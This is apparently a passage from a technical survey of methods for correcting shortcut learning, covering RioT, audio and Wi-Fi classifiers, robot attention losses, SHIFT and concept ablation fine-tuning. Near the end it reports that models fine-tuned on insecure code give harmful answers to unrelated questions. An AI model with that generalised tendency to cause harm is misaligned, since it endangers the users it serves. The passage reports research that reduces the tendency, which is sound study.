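Suppose a linear model takes a series of four values and has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so it responds to rapid alternation, and the input is also (1, −1, 1, −1). Ordinary integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiply the two and give (1, 1, 1, 1). That series is constant, so a mask on the alternating frequency would miss the model's reliance on alternation. RioT multiplies the weights by the absolute value of the input, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1). The Fourier transform of this series is (0, 0, 4, 0), and marking the alternating frequency produces a penalty of 16. With the same mask, a model that relies on a single time step, with attributions (0, 1, 0, 0), would get a penalty of only 1. Kraus and colleagues made the change to stop negative inputs from flipping the sign of the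 attributions, but it also matters for locating the frequency.

RioT was tested mostly on public datasets with added shortcuts. The clearest result comes from Sleep, a classification dataset given one shortcut in time and another in frequency. A network trained without the shortcuts scored 62%, and one trained with both scored 10%. Marking only the time steps raised the 10% to 24%, marking only the frequency lowered it to 4%, and marking both raised it to 48%. Evidently, the network could still use one shortcut when only the other was corrected.

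RioT also works for forecasting, where it averages the attributions for the many future time steps in each prediction. In one test, the researchers pasted some of the future values into the input, so that a model could copy the answer. On energy data, the copying raised one model's squared error from 0.23 to 0.96, and RioT reduced it to 0.45.

Annotating a small share of the examples gave most of the improvement. On a fault-detection dataset, accuracy was 74% with no masks, 88% with masks on 5% of the examples and 93% with masks on all of them. However, the validation data used to set the penalty strength contained none of the planted shortcuts, and real projects seldom have such data.

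Kraus and colleagues also recorded a dataset with a natural shortcut, from a high-speed press that makes metal parts. The task is to detect defective runs. The press's speed doesn't affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the sensor curve, and it was related to the label in the training data. An expert marked the parts of the curve that vary with speed. Marking two regions raised test accuracy from 66% to 78%. The team then saw that the corrected network was relying on other wrong regions, and extending the marks to four regions raised accuracy to 82%. A network trained on data without the confounder reached 95%. The uncorrected network's accuracy varied by 14 points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the remaining gap to 95% suggests that speed still affected the predictions.

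### Overlapping sounds and wireless signals

Sounds often overlap in time, which makes them harder to mark. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter or running liquid with a woman's speech. Removing the accompanying sound from the test clips lowered recall (averaged over the target class and everything else) from 0.94 to 0.87 for applause and from 0.85 to 0.58 for liquid. A dog classifier trained on clips with ticking clocks showed no such drop.

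Their method finds shortcuts but doesn't correct them. It silences short segments of a clip to see which ones matter, has six audio-language models describe the important segments, and uses another language model to collect recurring descriptions. This exposed three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only the description "continuous sound". A person could use such descriptions to decide what to mark, but when people laugh and clap at the same time, masking that moment to hide the laughter would also hide the applause. Marking frequencies would help only if the two sounds occupied different ones.

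For some signals, people can't tell by looking which features should matter. In *Next2You*, Fomichev, Abanto-Leon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to decide whether two devices are in the same room or car from one such signal, the strength and phase of Wi-Fi on many narrow frequency channels. They therefore used RRR without human annotations, as in find-another-explanation, and kept training new networks until the AUC fell below 0.85.

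Several networks with different features did well, and in parked cars as few as four features could be enough. The team proposed combining the networks to defend against an attacker who has collected data in a similar car or office. On such data, the networks with penalised features had AUCs 12 to 25 points lower than on legitimate data. The proposed rule accepts a device only if at least three networks have an AUC above 0.9. But calculating an AUC requires correct labels, which a device doesn't have when deciding whether to accept an unknown device.

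Penalising features didn't help against an attacker who transmits at higher power. The AUC on the lower Wi-Fi band fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Adding a tenth of the available high-power examples to the training data raised it to 0.93. When examples that break the shortcut are available, training on them can be simpler and more effective than a constraint.

### Robot policies

Newer robot controllers are built by fine-tuning large pretrained models, which process camera images and written instructions, on demonstrations of a task. These controllers often fail when there is an unfamiliar object on the table. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that steers the controller's attention weights towards the robot and the objects it needs.

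People first marked relevant objects in recordings of robots, and software carried the marks through each video. A small network learned from these marks to predict a mask for any camera image and instruction, with 1 for relevant areas and 0 for irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning adds a loss equal to the squared distance between the mask and the controller's layer-averaged attention over the image. The controller always receives the whole image, and the mask network isn't needed after training.

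The attention loss often conflicted with learning the task. Suppose the task loss pushes the weights along (1, 0) and the attention loss pushes them along (−1, 1). Adding the two would cancel the progress on the task, so the method removes the conflicting part and uses (0, 1) for attention. The method made this correction in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without the correction.

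The table gives success rates averaged over eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee. The cluttered scenes have three to five irrelevant objects on the tabletop.

| Controller | Familiar scenes: ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Familiar scenes: attention loss (%) | Cluttered scenes: ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Cluttered scenes: attention loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78 | 82 | 34 | 64 |
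| OpenVLA | 61 | 65 | 27 | 50 |
| π0.5 | 83 | 88 | 41 | 71 |
| Motus | 86 | 89 | 53 | 79 |

On a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 27% to 53% with distractors and from 60% to 69% without them. These results are much better than those attention losses achieved in visual question answering or radiology, and they measure what the robot does, not just where it attends.

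It is less clear whether the attention loss removed a *shortcut*. Most of the added objects were absent from the demonstrations, so the controllers could not have learned to rely on them. New clutter may simply confuse a controller. One real task comes closer to testing for a shortcut, because a cabinet door that was closed in every demonstration was open in the test. Success on that task rose from 23% to 53% with the attention loss. Background information may also leak into the relevant patches in earlier layers, as it did with late masking.

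### Visual grounding in vision-language models

Losses such as HINT reward a model for relying on the image region that people consider relevant to a question. In visual question answering, the gains from these losses often remained when random annotations replaced the human ones. Even a model that looks at the right objects can reason badly, as Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) point out in *GridVQA-X*.

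The researchers generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one version, every red square is to the left of the circle, so a model can count red squares and ignore the rest of the question. The other version has extra red squares elsewhere, so counting them all gives the wrong answer. The researchers trained one model on each version and found that widely used explainers failed to distinguish the model that used spatial relations from the one that only counted.

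Both models would satisfy a loss that rewards attribution on the red squares. Adding the blue circle to the relevant region might help, but the model could attend to the circle without using its position. If the explainer also gives similar attributions for the two kinds of reasoning, a loss based on those attributions would do little to correct the model. Adding red squares in the wrong places is a more direct remedy.

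### Marking features inside a language model

In SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), people judge a model's internal features instead of marking words in the text. Marking words in a biography can't remove every trace of the person's gender, which may show in names, pronouns, hobbies and phrasing. SHIFT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most.

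Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and no exceptions existed for a group method to use. The procedure was:

1. Train the classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate which sparse features affect its output.
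3. Have a person read what activates each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier with them removed.

If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and $I$ is the set of irrelevant features, step 4 replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a-\sum_{i\in I} f_i\,d_i$$

The person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after retraining, which matches a classifier trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 24% to 89% with retraining. One set of judgements covered every biography, so the human effort didn't grow with dataset size. The method depends on the autoencoder finding separate features for gender and profession, and on a person being able to recognise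 them.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea while a language model is learning. The researchers find directions in the model's activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. A person reads examples and picks the unwanted directions. During fine-tuning, the method removes them from the activations at every step:

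$$a-VV^{\top}a$$

where the columns of $V$ are the unwanted directions, at right angles to each other and scaled to length 1. After fine-tuning, the model runs without this step.

The main test used models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. The training data contain only code, so they are consistent with both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a general tendency to cause harm. Removing directions that people associated with the general tendency reduced harmful answers about tenfold, while the models still learned the coding task.

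Ablation during fine-tuning works differently from a penalty. It can stop a model from learning a new dependence on a feature, but it doesn't necessarily remove an old one. In the two-feature logistic regression, setting the second feature to zero during training makes the gradient for its weight zero, so the weight keeps its starting value. If the pretrained model already relied on that feature, the model will rely on it again when the ablation ends.

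### Computing cost and model size

Gradient penalties require a second differentiation, but Kraus and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is easy to manage for a large model. They point out that training needs only the product of the second derivatives with one vector, which software can compute with additional passes through the network. The full table of second derivatives, which training never needs, would contain about 43 trillion numbers for BERT, with 110 million weights and a text of 512 word pieces.

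The extra computation is small compared with building the table, but not compared with ordinary training. Heo, Friedrich and their colleagues found that RRR took roughly two to five times as long as ordinary training on image networks, and Rieger and colleagues put its memory use at more than double. These increases matter little for a press sensor, but a developer whose model already fills the available memory would need more hardware or smaller batches.

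Constraints on internal quantities avoid most of this overhead. A model already computes its attention weights when it runs, so matching them to a mask needs no second differentiation, although the robot method needs separate gradients for its two losses. Concept ablation adds only a few multiplications per layer once someone has found the directions.

These methods have been used on models of very different sizes. BERT is the largest model in these experiments to be trained with gradient penalties on text. SHIFT has worked on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, and attention losses have worked on robot controllers with roughly 7 to 8 billion. Casademunt and colleagues used concept ablation on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, almost 300 times the size of BERT. But their test measured an unwanted general tendency, while Decoy IMDB measured reliance on a known cue, so their use of a larger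 model doesn't show that concept ablation removes shortcuts more reliably.
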